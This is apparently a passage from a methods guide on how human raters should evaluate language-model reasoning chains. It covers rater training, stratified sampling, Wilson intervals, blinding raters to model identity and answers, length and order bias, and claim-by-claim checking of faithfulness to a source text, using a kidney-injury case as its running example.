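Raters who join late need the same preparation as those who started earlier. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined in the third round and marked 67% of items as stigmatizing, while the two returning annotators marked 30% and 25%. Exact agreement was 39% in that round, compared with 66% across all rounds.

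### Whether training raises agreement

Training raters often seems to improve agreement, but the evidence is mixed. In Bayerl and Paul's pooled studies, trained annotators agreed 81% of the time and untrained ones 70%. Agreement was 86% with intensive training and 75% with light training, but only five studies contributed to the figure for intensive training. These comparisons are also between different projects, and projects that train raters intensively may also write better instructions.

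Raters sometimes become much more consistent after training or practice. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, the reliability of people rating doctors' teaching rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. For *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten annotators labelled three batches of 50 documents and discussed their disagreements after each batch. Their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then 0.88. The researchers also revised the guidelines after each batch, so clearer rules may explain as much of the gain as practice does.

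Results with medical examiners are less encouraging. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found inconsistent effects. In some, training made examiners stricter without making them much more consistent. Where it helped, it seemed to help most with borderline performances. A second review, *Rater Training in Medical Education*, describes a study of eight surgeons in which the untrained group was already at 0.80, which left little room to improve.

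Higher agreement may not mean better ratings, because raters can agree more closely by avoiding the ends of the scale. In *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, intensive training may have brought psychiatrists' estimates closer together, but it did not change reliability, which is how well the ratings distinguish one patient from another. Practice without feedback may not improve agreement much. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people each label about 200 dialogues for techniques of social influence. The annotators became faster and felt more competent, but agreement between them rose only from 0.319 to 0.327.

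Training therefore seems most useful when raters initially interpret the rubric differently, and less likely to help when the cases themselves are hard.

### Choosing the chains

A random sample is the simplest way to estimate how often a model reasons badly, but it may contain few examples of what the researchers most want to study. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a random sample of 40 reasoning chains will contain about four wrong answers.

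A stratified sample solves this by taking a fixed number from each group, such as each type of question, or right and wrong answers. The researchers then have to weight each group's result by its share of all the outputs. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and raters read 50 chains with right answers and 50 with wrong ones. They find serious errors in 5 of the first group (10%) and 40 of the second (80%). The raw rate is 45%, but the estimate for the model is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24%. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which drew 15 items from each of nine models, states that its figures describe the sample and not the average over all outputs.

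If the raters had read only wrong answers, they would have found a rate of 80% and could not have calculated the 24% rate from it. They would also have missed every right answer with faulty reasoning, the main thing accuracy can't detect. A sample of wrong answers is still useful for learning what kinds of errors a model makes.

Researchers comparing models should give them all the same questions, so that none gets an easier set. They also shouldn't choose questions because one of the models failed on them, since that inflates its error rate relative to the others.

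Difficulty also affects agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by whether several language models gave them the same label. Experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time where the models disagreed. A panel that looks reliable on easy reasoning chains may therefore not be reliable on difficult ones.

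### Planted errors and repeated chains

Researchers can test raters' attention by planting errors, for example by taking a sound chain and changing "2.3 on day 3" to "2.3 on day 2". Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, did this with PhD-level specialists who were checking claims in AI-written research reports. Hidden claims with known answers made up 25% of the items, and four in five of these were false. The specialists worked in fields where they had published and knew they had to pass hidden tests for full pay, but they labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Given the mix of true and false claims, they must have mislabelled between about a quarter and a half of the false ones.

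Raters of clinical chains may do better, because checking a claim against a short note is much easier than checking it against a whole scientific literature. But the result shows that credentials and motivation aren't enough. Planted errors should resemble the model's real ones. They should also be fairly rare, because raters who keep finding errors may start to expect them. Researchers have to leave the planted errors out when they calculate the model's error rate.

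Giving raters some chains twice shows whether they are consistent with themselves. Markiewicz and colleagues gave each annotator the same 30 texts at the start and again at the end, after two weeks of other work. Many annotations changed. For example, experts listed an average of 2.3 possible consequences per text the first time and 3.3 the second, while the non-experts' average stayed at about 2.5. The experts may have learned to notice more, but we can't expect raters whose judgements shift to agree closely with others. The repeats need to be far enough apart that raters don't remember their answers, and only the first rating should count towards the results.

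### What 40 chains can show

Suppose raters find a serious error in 4 of 40 randomly chosen chains. The observed rate is 10%, but another 40 chains would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is suitable for small samples. For an observed proportion p, a sample of n and z = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

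With p = 0.1 and n = 40, this gives 13.5% ± 9.5 points, so the model might make serious errors in about 4% to 23% of chains. Finding no errors in 30 chains isn't conclusive either, since the interval is then 0% to 11%.

If a second model has serious errors in 10 of 40 chains (25%), its interval is about 14% to 40%, which overlaps with the first model's. Overlap alone doesn't show whether two models differ, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals and here treats the samples as independent, gives a range from 2 points in the second model's favour to 31 points in the first's. The first model is probably better, but these results don't rule out that the two are equal.

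Researchers would need about 100 chains per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 10% and 25%. For rates of 10% and 15%, they would need nearly 700. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces these numbers. Ratings of the same chain aren't independent, so 40 chains with three raters each can't be counted as 120 chains, and the steps in a chain can't be counted as independent samples either.

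The interval will also be too low if the raters missed any serious errors. If they catch only two out of three planted errors, the 4 errors they found probably mean there were about 6, and the best estimate rises from 10% to 15%.

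## What to hide from raters, and how to check that it stayed hidden

After choosing the raters and the chains, researchers have to decide what else each rater will see, because this information can sway scores. For example, a rater may more easily forgive the misreading of the blood pressure in the kidney chain if the chain appears under the name of a model the rater uses every day.

| Information | How it could sway a rater | What to do with it |
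|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the chain | Raters may favour a model they use or admire | Replace the name with a random code, different for each chain |
| Whether a person or a model wrote it | Raters may mark down text they think a machine wrote | Delete phrases such as "as an AI" and use one layout for everything |
| The prompt the model received | Raters may expect more from a model told to act as an expert | Show the question without the instructions around it |
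| The model's final answer | A right answer may make the reasoning look better than it is | Hold it back until the rater has scored the reasoning |
| The reference answer | Raters may compare the chain with this answer instead of with its own premises | Leave it out, or show it last |
| Other raters' scores | Raters may drift towards a colleague's view | Collect all scores before any discussion |
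| The study's hypothesis | Raters may find what the researchers hope for | Explain the task but not the expected result |

Each chain should have its own code, because a fixed label such as "model A" hides only the model's name. After 20 chains, a rater may have formed an opinion of model A and let it affect the next rating.

Studies differ in how much they tell raters about the comparison. *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* gave evaluators two answers to each question about a heart disease without mentioning that an AI had written one of them. Raters in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* knew that the study compared types of response, but not which type they were reading. Telling raters less gives them less to look for, though many will now suspect that a model is involved regardless.

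### How much labels sway readers

Most of the experiments here test labels that attribute a text to a person or a machine. In *Human or machine?*, participants gave translations labelled as human an average score of 13.67 out of 15, and those labelled as AI 12.35. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. They chose the AI-written passage 13.7 percentage points more often when the labels were swapped than when they were accurate. The original labels named GPT-4 and the human author, but plain labels such as "AI-authored" had a similar effect, so GPT-4's reputation doesn't explain the result.

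Author labels don't always have a detectable effect on ratings. In *Know Your Author* (2026), about 250 readers rated short stories, and the average was 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was statistically significant, though a study of this size could have missed a modest effect.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) had the same five physicians rate answers from three models, first knowing which model wrote each answer and later without knowing. The median rating was 4 out of 5 both times. However, the physicians brought different cases to each stage, and they prompted the models themselves only in the first. In the second, researchers prompted the models and gave all the answers a similar layout, length and style. Any of these changes could have offset an effect of knowing which model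 wrote the answer.

None of these experiments used reasoning chains, and none tested whether raters favour one model's name over another's. A rater who has to point to the sentence that contradicts a claim probably has less room for bias than one who gives an overall impression. Still, hiding model names takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if the bias turns out to be small.

### Length and order

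Researchers can't hide the length of a reasoning chain, and raters often prefer longer texts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had people choose between answers to everyday questions, some about 100 words long and others about 50. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Crowd workers rated long answers with several major factual errors (1025) above short correct ones (970). Annotators with master's degrees rated the short correct answers higher (1029 against 892), but they still preferred long answers with one minor error (1137) to short correct ones.

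In *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson's disease tasks* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2026), two specialists scored 1,800 responses without knowing which model wrote them. Longer responses got higher scores for clinical reasoning and overall quality, but not for factual accuracy. Longer responses may contain more reasoning, so the higher scores aren't necessarily a sign of bias. It is safest to ask every model for responses of similar length and report word counts beside the ratings.

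The order in which raters see answers also affects their judgments. Wu and Aji's more educated annotators tended to favour the second of two answers. When raters score chains one at a time, a mediocre chain may look good after a terrible one, and raters may get tired or stricter as they go. Researchers can limit these effects by giving each rater a different random order. If several models answer the same case, showing their chains together saves time because the rater reads the note only once. Each model should then come first equally often.

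### Hiding the answer: the anaesthesia-risk study

Hiding the model's final answer is harder than hiding its name, because raters need the answer to score one of the three dimensions. A 2026 study of anaesthesia risk shows the benefits and drawbacks of hiding the answer throughout.

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, trained a small Llama 3 model to read patients' records before surgery and assign a risk class. The study used classes I (healthy) to V (close to death). The model also wrote a rationale, a short explanation of the factors behind the class.

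To check the rationales, the team drew 40 cases at random from the test set, stratified to cover classes I to IV. Two board-certified anaesthesiologists independently read each patient's record and the rationale, in random order. They didn't know which model had written it or which class it had predicted. They rated two things:

- **Factual accuracy**, on three levels: no hallucination, a minor one (an unsupported detail that doesn't affect the risk assessment) or a major one (clinically incorrect or potentially misleading for the assessment).
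- **Clinical coherence**, yes or no: whether the rationale fits the principles of the classification system.

The anaesthesiologists found no hallucination in 86.25% of the 80 ratings of the trained model, a minor one in 7.5% and a major one in 6.25%. They judged the rationale coherent in 91.25% of ratings. The stratified sample may have over-represented classes I and IV, because together they make up under 5% of the hospital's patients.

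The two raters gave the same label at least 87.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22 to 0.44, while another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, was 0.85 to 0.87. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the large share of top ratings, which is known to lower kappa. That explanation is reasonable, but the raters also agreed poorly on which rationales were bad. The published figures imply that six rationales were judged incoherent by at least one rater, and only one by both.

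Hiding the predicted class kept the raters from scoring a rationale higher or lower because the model had got the class right or wrong. Chen and colleagues didn't collect ratings with the class visible, so their study can't show how much difference hiding it made. Hiding the class also kept the raters from judging reasoning-answer alignment. They couldn't notice, for example, if a rationale described a mildly ill patient but the model had assigned class IV.

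Blinding to the model's identity may have been weaker. The raters also read rationales from the untrained version of Llama 3, which produced instructions or template text instead of an explanation in 10 of the 40 cases. Chen and colleagues name this as a possible source of bias. An anaesthesiologist who had seen a few of these outputs would probably have recognized later ones as coming from the same model.

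### Releasing the answer in stages

Showing the answer from the start has its own drawback, because a rater who has seen it may score the rest of the chain differently. In the kidney case, a specialist who sees that the model answered "contrast" may skim the steps and assume that they lead there. If the specialist also sees that the reference answer is contrast, step 4 looks plainly wrong, and the specialist may be tempted to mark it "fails" instead of "overreaches", though its support hasn't changed. In the human check by Pathak and colleagues, annotators could see the reference answer while scoring, so their ratings were open to this influence.

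A solution is to release the information in stages. This is a design proposal, and it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

1. **Show the source text, the question and the chain**, without the model's separately stated answer. The rater scores source faithfulness and inference quality.
2. **Ask which answer the chain supports.** The rater writes it down, or writes "none" if the chain doesn't settle on one. The software then locks the scores.
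3. **Reveal the model's stated answer.** The rater compares it with what they wrote and marks alignment as a match, open or a conflict.
4. **Reveal the reference answer only if a later question needs it**, such as whether acting on the model's answer would harm the patient.

A rater of the kidney chain would score its four steps and write down its conclusion, "low blood pressure", before seeing the model's answer, "contrast". The rater would then mark a conflict. Because the rater has already written down the chain's conclusion, they can't easily persuade themselves afterwards that the chain supported "contrast".

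Showing raters the reasoning before the answer works only if the two can be separated. Xie, Wei and colleagues told their models to give the correct answer first and the analysis second, so raters who read from the top learn the answer before any of the reasoning. Researchers should ask models for the reasoning steps first and the answer in a separate field. But they should keep any conclusions that appear within the steps, because raters need to judge inferences such as "so low pressure is the likeliest cause."

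Staging also cannot hide everything. Most chains argue for the answer the model gives, so raters will usually guess that answer before they see it. Specialists can also work out the right answer and will often know whether the chain has reached it. Staging will probably help most when a chain conflicts with the model's answer.

A pilot could measure how much the final answer sways raters. Before any scoring, researchers would show half the raters each chain with a correct answer and the other half the same chain with an incorrect one. Since the source text and the steps are identical, any consistent difference in the scores for source faithfulness or inference quality must come from the answer.

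A cheaper method is to let raters revise their scores after the reveal and keep both versions. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) used this method to study authorship disclosure. Participants rated their impression of a text's author, then answered the same questions again after learning that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text. They also explained any changes. This method may underestimate the effect of the reveal because people like to appear consistent. The main results should use the scores locked before the reveal.

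### Why a hidden name may not stay hidden

Some information is visible in the text itself. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,600 responses from 11 models to the same 150 health questions in English and Chinese. Two bilingual reviewers scored the responses in random order and didn't learn which model had written each one until they had agreed on final scores. Keeping model names hidden while reviewers discuss disagreements is good practice. But the reviewers could see which language they were reading, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some models have recognizable styles.

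Wu and colleagues' most robust finding was that DeepSeek's answers were harder to understand in English than in Chinese, compared with other models' answers. A general preference for Chinese text can't explain this, because it would have lowered every model's English scores. A bias against DeepSeek's English in particular could explain it, but only if the reviewers recognized DeepSeek, so the finding depends on how well the names stayed hidden. Wu and colleagues don't report a test of that. They argue that the volume of responses made it difficult to identify models reliably, but it could equally have made it easier, since each reviewer read about 600 responses from each model and could have learned its habits. The reviewers had also translated the questions themselves, so they knew what the study was comparing.

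Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots from 2024 had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When they replaced every word with a placeholder, leaving only formatting such as headings and bold text, accuracy was still 73.1%.

Disguising the text lowered accuracy surprisingly little. For four smaller models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4% with instructions to write in plain text, and to 93.0% with instructions to use at most 100 words. For the chatbots, accuracy was still 91.4% after another model paraphrased the responses. Paraphrasing is a poor choice for a rating study, because it could also change the claims that raters are supposed to check.

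This classifier trained on 10,000 responses from each model, which human raters don't do. But with only ten training samples, Sun and colleagues still got 40% accuracy on the four smaller models, where chance is 25%. A rater who uses one of the models daily has seen far more than ten examples of its writing.

Newer models can do this without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, one text at a time. It named the right developer for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35.1% of texts from eight other developers. It rarely named the exact model, and did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Two versions of a model from the same developer are therefore probably easier to disguise than models from rival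 developers. Reasoning chains may also contain fewer clues than stories. Raters shouldn't paste chains into a chatbot, since its answer could reveal what the researchers have hidden.

Removing the obvious clues is still worthwhile. A short script can strip headings, bold text and bullet points, and standardize quotation marks and the spacing around dashes, which Desai and colleagues found to be typical of particular developers. The script should not change any words except phrases in which a model names itself. Researchers should apply it to every chain and keep the originals.

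### Asking raters to guess

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters who they think wrote each text and comparing their guesses with chance. This question should come last, as it did in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, where physicians rated each answer's quality, marked whether it was potentially harmful, and then guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. But if the question follows every item, raters may come to expect it and start looking for clues. Researchers could instead wait until a rater has finished all the scoring, then show a random subset of the chains again and ask for a guess, a confidence level and a reason.

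Blinding failed almost completely in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), in which three evaluators compared answers by physicians and by ChatGPT 3.5 to 70 questions about medication. The team had removed giveaway sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence", labelled the answers A and B, and put them in random order. Two evaluators still identified ChatGPT's answer every time, and the third missed only one. Length was an obvious clue, since ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. The evaluators also saw both answers side by side, which makes guessing easier.

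Krichevsky and colleagues call this "de facto unblinding" and warn that it may have biased the ratings. It probably doesn't account for the whole result, because the median score for quality of information was 5 out of 5 for the physicians and 2 for ChatGPT, a far larger gap than the one that labels produced in *Human or machine?*. In a study with a gap of a few tenths of a point, unblinding might explain all of it.

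The score expected by chance depends on the mix of texts and on how often raters give each answer. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), models had played the therapist in two-thirds of the transcripts. Two experts guessed correctly whether the therapist was a human or an AI 56% of the time, which the paper compares with a chance level of 67%. But 67% is the score of someone who always answers "AI", and the experts gave that answer for only about 56% of transcripts. Someone guessing at random at that rate would be right about 52% of the time (0.56 × 0.67 + 0.44 × 0.33), so the experts scored slightly above chance. With several models, the chance level is each model's share of the texts multiplied by its share of the guesses, summed over all the models.

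When a rater makes few guesses, a score near chance doesn't prove that the blinding worked. Suppose a rater guesses which of four models wrote each of 40 reasoning chains, ten from each model. Chance alone would give about ten correct guesses, and 16 or more less than 3% of the time. But a rater whose true accuracy is 35% would still score below 16 about two times in three.

Wrong guesses can also affect scores. The clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* guessed authorship at about chance level, yet gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. If guesses are unrelated to the real source, this bias adds noise but doesn't favour either source on average. If raters guess better than chance, it can favour one model over another.

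The link between guesses and scores is hard to interpret, however, because liking a text may lead people to guess that a human wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) argues this about art and poetry, partly by reanalysing an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each one. Raters of reasoning chains might similarly attribute the chains they like best to whichever model they think is strongest.

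If raters do guess better than chance, researchers should report:

- **The accuracy of the guesses**, with an interval and the chance level, for each rater and each model. One model may be easy to recognize while the others are not.
- **The clues that raters mention.** If most of them mention length or formatting, a follow-up study can control for it.
- **Whether scores depend on recognition.** *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) tested whether participants who could tell therapists' answers from models' answers rated them differently, and found no significant relationship.
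- **The model comparison for chains whose source the rater guessed wrongly.** If the gap between models disappears there, bias is a plausible explanation. It isn't proof, because quality may have influenced the guesses. When raters recognize nearly everything, as Krichevsky and colleagues' evaluators did, too few wrong guesses remain for this analysis.

Researchers should describe the blinding accurately, for example as "we removed model names, but raters identified the model in 60% of chains". Readers can then decide how much weight to give a small difference between models.

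## Rating faithfulness to the source text

Raters can start by judging faithfulness to the source, with the model's name and final answer hidden. They compare what the reasoning chain attributes to the source text with the text itself. This mostly takes careful reading, but claims that almost match the text and facts that the chain never mentions are harder to judge.

### Checking one claim at a time

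Researchers do the first two parts of the procedure before rating starts, and raters do the rest.

1. **Split each step into claims.** For *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against patients' records. On model-written summaries, their agreement was 88.5% for single claims and 84.7% for whole sentences. Splitting can also create errors. From a sentence listing several tests and several conditions they had ruled out, a model extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which no heart ultrasound could show. Someone should therefore compare the claims with the original chain before raters see them.
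2. **Make each claim readable alone.** Replace words such as "it" and "the drug" with what they refer to, and keep every "possibly" and "about".
3. **Find the relevant passage.** Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, found this the slowest part of the work and used a tool that highlights likely passages. Such a tool saves time, but a rater who relies on it may never reach a passage that contradicts the claim.
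4. **Label the claim** as supported, absent or contradicted. Many studies also use "partly supported". Once someone has split the steps, that label usually means that a claim needs splitting again or that it overstates the text.
5. **Record the passage word for word.** The instructions for a model judge in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) reject any quotation with even minor rewording. They also let the judge combine passages from several documents, which human raters will need to do with long records.
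6. **Judge severity.** Under the rubric above, a fault is material if the chain's own conclusion depends on it.

For the kidney chain, the record would look like this:

| Part of the chain | Label | Passage in the note | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: creatinine rose from 1.1 to 2.3 | Supported | "Creatinine 1.1 on day 1 and 2.3 on day 3" | – |
| Step 2: blood pressure was low on day 2 | Contradicted | "Blood pressure was normal on day 2" | Yes |
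| Step 3: low pressure can injure the kidney | Not rated | – | – |
| Step 4: low pressure is the likeliest cause | Not rated (an inference) | – | – |
| Never mentioned | Omission | "Contrast given on day 1" | Yes |

Claims the source doesn't mention are harder to label than claims it contradicts, because a rater can stop at a contradiction but has to read the whole source to confirm that support is missing. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested language models on 3,396 claims about New York court decisions and found that the models also detected contradictions more reliably than missing support.

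Clinicians also disagree about these claims. When at least one of the three clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study labelled a claim from a model-written summary "not supported", agreement was only 34%. This figure is low partly because the subset excludes every claim that all three accepted. But when one clinician dissents, one of the three pairs still agrees, so agreement would be about the same if every claim in the subset had a single dissenter. A study that counts a claim as unsupported only when most raters say so could discard many of these labels, and some of the dissenters may have been the only ones to find the problem.

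To rate a claim that a document does *not* contain something, a rater has to search the whole document and record having done so. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each claim in a legal answer against the clause it cites. In one answer, the claim was that a contract does not address ownership of intellectual property, and the cited clause was about revenue sharing. The system marked the claim unsupported, which was correct for that clause, but no single clause could have supported the claim.

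The clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study spent 1,618 hours in total giving each statement three labels, or about two and a half minutes per label. They had to search long hospital records, so checking a statement against a short note should take much less time.

### Background knowledge

Step 3 of the kidney chain is easy to set aside because it is about kidneys in general. A claim such as "the patient was anemic" is harder when the note gives only a low hemoglobin level. Studies have dealt with such claims in three ways:

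- **Reject them.** The instructions for the model judge in *FaithRL* (2026) are to decide strictly on the evidence and ignore world knowledge.
- **Accept common inferences.** *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* counted anemia as supported by low hemoglobin, and hypertension as supported by elevated blood pressure. The first is close to a definition. The second is riskier, since pain or anxiety can cause a single high reading.
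- **Label them separately.** Ding and colleagues use "out-dependent" for a sentence that follows from the document only with outside knowledge. One document reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had worn a green jacket, and the summary stated that he had won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would call that supported, while other readers would have to look it up. Annotators who chose this label had to cite a reliable web page.

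Whether a study counts out-dependent sentences as unfaithful can change its main result. Ding and colleagues labelled about 15% of 2,044 summary sentences as unfaithful and 9% as out-dependent. Counting both groups as unfaithful would raise the rate from about 15% to 24%.

A separate label seems best, because readers can then apply whichever policy they prefer. The rubric above treats such a claim as an inference. But if the chain presents it as stated in the note, raters can mark it absent and add a tag such as "follows with medical knowledge".

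### "Unsupported" does not mean "false"

The REVEAL dataset shows how easily readers could misinterpret these labels. Its reasoning chains come from GPT-3 and two other models from the same period, so its error rates are out of date. Jacovi and colleagues' annotators found full support for 43.8% of the steps that introduced new information and no support for 38.6%. The rest were either contradicted or only partly supported. At least one step lacked full support in 77.3% of chains, but only 18.5% of chains had a logically incorrect step.

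It would be natural to conclude that the models had made up more than a third of their facts. But when Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of the unsupported steps, only 19 were false. The other 21 were true, but lacked support for various reasons:

- In 13, the Wikipedia paragraph was relevant, but a reader needed further knowledge or reasoning to connect it to the step, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga.
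- In 6, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs.
- One step contained two claims, and the paragraph supported only one of them.
- One step mentioned "Brown", and the search had not picked up that this meant Jaylen Brown.

With a sample of 40, the true share of false steps could be from about 33% to 63%. Jacovi and colleagues attribute roughly half of the unsupported cases to imperfect retrieval. That estimate holds only if missing background knowledge counts as a retrieval failure, because the retrieved paragraphs were irrelevant in only seven of the 40.

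REVEAL's models answered from memory, and the researchers looked for evidence afterwards, so the label "unsupported" partly reflected how well the search worked. When a model works from a source text, a claim missing from that text is a fault even if it is true. If the kidney chain had stated that the patient was elderly, it would have attributed to the note something the note doesn't contain, whatever the patient's age. Researchers should still report such claims as "absent from the note" and not as "false", because the raters haven't checked whether they are true. A faithful chain can also be wrong because, as Chung and colleagues point out, medical records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text, which the chain may repeat.

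### Claims that almost match the text

A claim can use the same words as the source text and still go beyond it. Suppose a note records "possible pneumonia" and the reasoning chain states that the patient has pneumonia. A rater who checks the note for pneumonia will find it and may not notice that the chain dropped "possible". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which covers summaries of financial texts, lists dropped qualifiers as a separate type of error, alongside over-generalization and merging two statements into a false one.

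Summaries can also weaken a claim from the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) has a separate label for this, which applies, for example, when the document states that a study proved something and the summary is less definite. In reasoning chains, strengthening a claim is probably the greater danger, because later steps build on the stronger version. Raters can mark a strengthened claim absent and tag it "overstated", since the text supports only the weaker version.

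A summary can also overstate its source by adding a cause. One of the hospital summaries in Chung and colleagues' study stated that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock. The patient was in septic shock and was intubated, but the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason for the intubation. Raters therefore have to check the causal link as well as the two facts it connects.

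Small numerical errors are the easiest to miss. In *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), three financial experts labeled claims in 1,200 answers about company reports and agreed well (a kappa of 0.83). An automatic checker caught only 71.4% of wrong figures that were within 5% of the true value, compared with about 90% of errors overall. Human raters may have similar trouble, so it helps to have them copy the figure from the source text before comparing. For calculated figures such as profit margins, Guo and colleagues' system repeats the calculation and allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding.

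Raters need to take the same care with dates. "Blood pressure was normal on day 2" doesn't support "blood pressure stayed normal". The source text may also give two values for the same thing, for example when a company restates its earnings. Guo and colleagues' system uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict. That is reasonable for accounts, but a later clinical note may describe a later day rather than correct the earlier note. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) has an "unsettled" label for claims on which valid sources conflict, and raters of clinical chains could use the same label.

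### What the chain leaves out

Checking a model's claims one by one can't reveal a fact the model left out, because none of the claims mention it. Even if step 2 of the kidney chain had been accurate, a rater checking the claims would have no reason to look at the note's sentence about contrast.

Raters need to check the output against the source and the source against the output, as Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had 50 doctors review 450 clinical notes that a model had written from transcripts of consultations. For each note, two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript to find unsupported content, then searched the transcript for relevant content missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Errors counted as major if they could change the patient's diagnosis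 or treatment.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content in the notes | 12,999 | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Transcript content missing from the notes | 49,590 | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

Unsupported content was more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), but major omissions outnumbered major cases of unsupported content by more than three to one. Several omitted sentences may concern the same fact, so the true ratio could be lower. Still, doctors who checked only whether the transcript supported the note would have missed most of the major errors.

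A reasoning chain can properly leave out most of its source text, since it isn't a summary. An omission matters if the missing fact would weaken or change the conclusion. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on company filings, has a related error category for answers that fail to combine evidence, for instance by ignoring conflicting values.

To find these omissions, a specialist who hasn't seen any of the chains could read the source text and question, then list the facts a sound answer must address. For the kidney note, the list would be the rise in creatinine, the contrast and the normal blood pressure. Raters then check whether each chain uses or addresses every item. The list takes a few minutes to write and can be used for every model's answer to that question. Raters should record omissions separately from the claim labels, because a chain can be one-sided even when everything it reports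 is accurate.

### From claims to a score for the chain

Researchers usually want one result per chain and have three common ways to get it. A claim average is the share of claims that the source text supports. A worst-claim rule fails the chain if any claim lacks support. A severity rule fails it only if a material claim lacks support. The table shows the result of each method for the kidney chain and three invented alternatives.

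| Chain | Claim average | Worst-claim rule | Severity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original:** creatinine rose from 1.1 to 2.3; pressure was low; so low pressure is likeliest | 1 of 2 (50%) | Fail | Fail |
| **Wrong value:** creatinine rose from 1.2 to 2.3; the patient had contrast; pressure was normal; so contrast is likeliest | 2 of 3 (67%) | Fail | Pass |
| **Wrong pressure:** creatinine rose from 1.1 to 2.3; the patient had contrast; pressure was low; so low pressure is likeliest | 2 of 3 (67%) | Fail | Fail |
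| **Dehydration:** creatinine rose from 1.1 to 2.3; dehydration can injure the kidney; so dehydration is likeliest | 1 of 1 (100%) | Pass | Pass |

The claim average is best for comparing how often models misreport their sources, since every claim contributes to it. But it gives the same score to a harmless creatinine error and to the misreading that produced the wrong conclusion. It also depends on how finely someone splits the steps. If "creatinine rose from 1.1 to 2.3" counted as two claims, the original chain's score would rise from 50% to 67%. A model can also raise its average by restating unneeded facts from the note.

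The worst-claim rule is right when any error is unacceptable, for example when the chain will go into a patient's record. It gives much worse results than averaging the same ratings. In Asgari and colleagues' study, 191 sentences (1.47%) had unsupported content. If each had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have failed under this rule. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Readers can't compare these rates without knowing the unit and the rule behind each one.

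The severity rule is best when the question is whether someone could rely on the conclusion. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses a version with more than two outcomes, in which an answer is "unsupported" if the context doesn't support its main conclusion and "partially supported" if only a secondary claim lacks support. The drawback is that raters also have to judge what the conclusion depends on, and they may disagree. None of the rules catches the dehydration chain, which reports the note accurately but ignores the contrast, so the omission check has to be reported separately.

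Whichever rule they choose, researchers should have software apply it to the claim labels. People who give one overall verdict don't seem to follow the worst-claim rule, even when the definition of faithfulness requires it. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five models judge each sentence in four sets of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful as a whole. On two sets, the human labels correlated better with a model's average sentence judgement than with its worst one, and this was true for all five models. On the other two, it was true for three of the five, and the gaps were mostly small.

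That could partly reflect the models' own mistakes, so an annotator also reviewed summaries that people had passed even though all five models had flagged a sentence in them. The annotator confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. The original raters had apparently missed these errors or judged the summaries accurate enough.

### A single score for the whole chain

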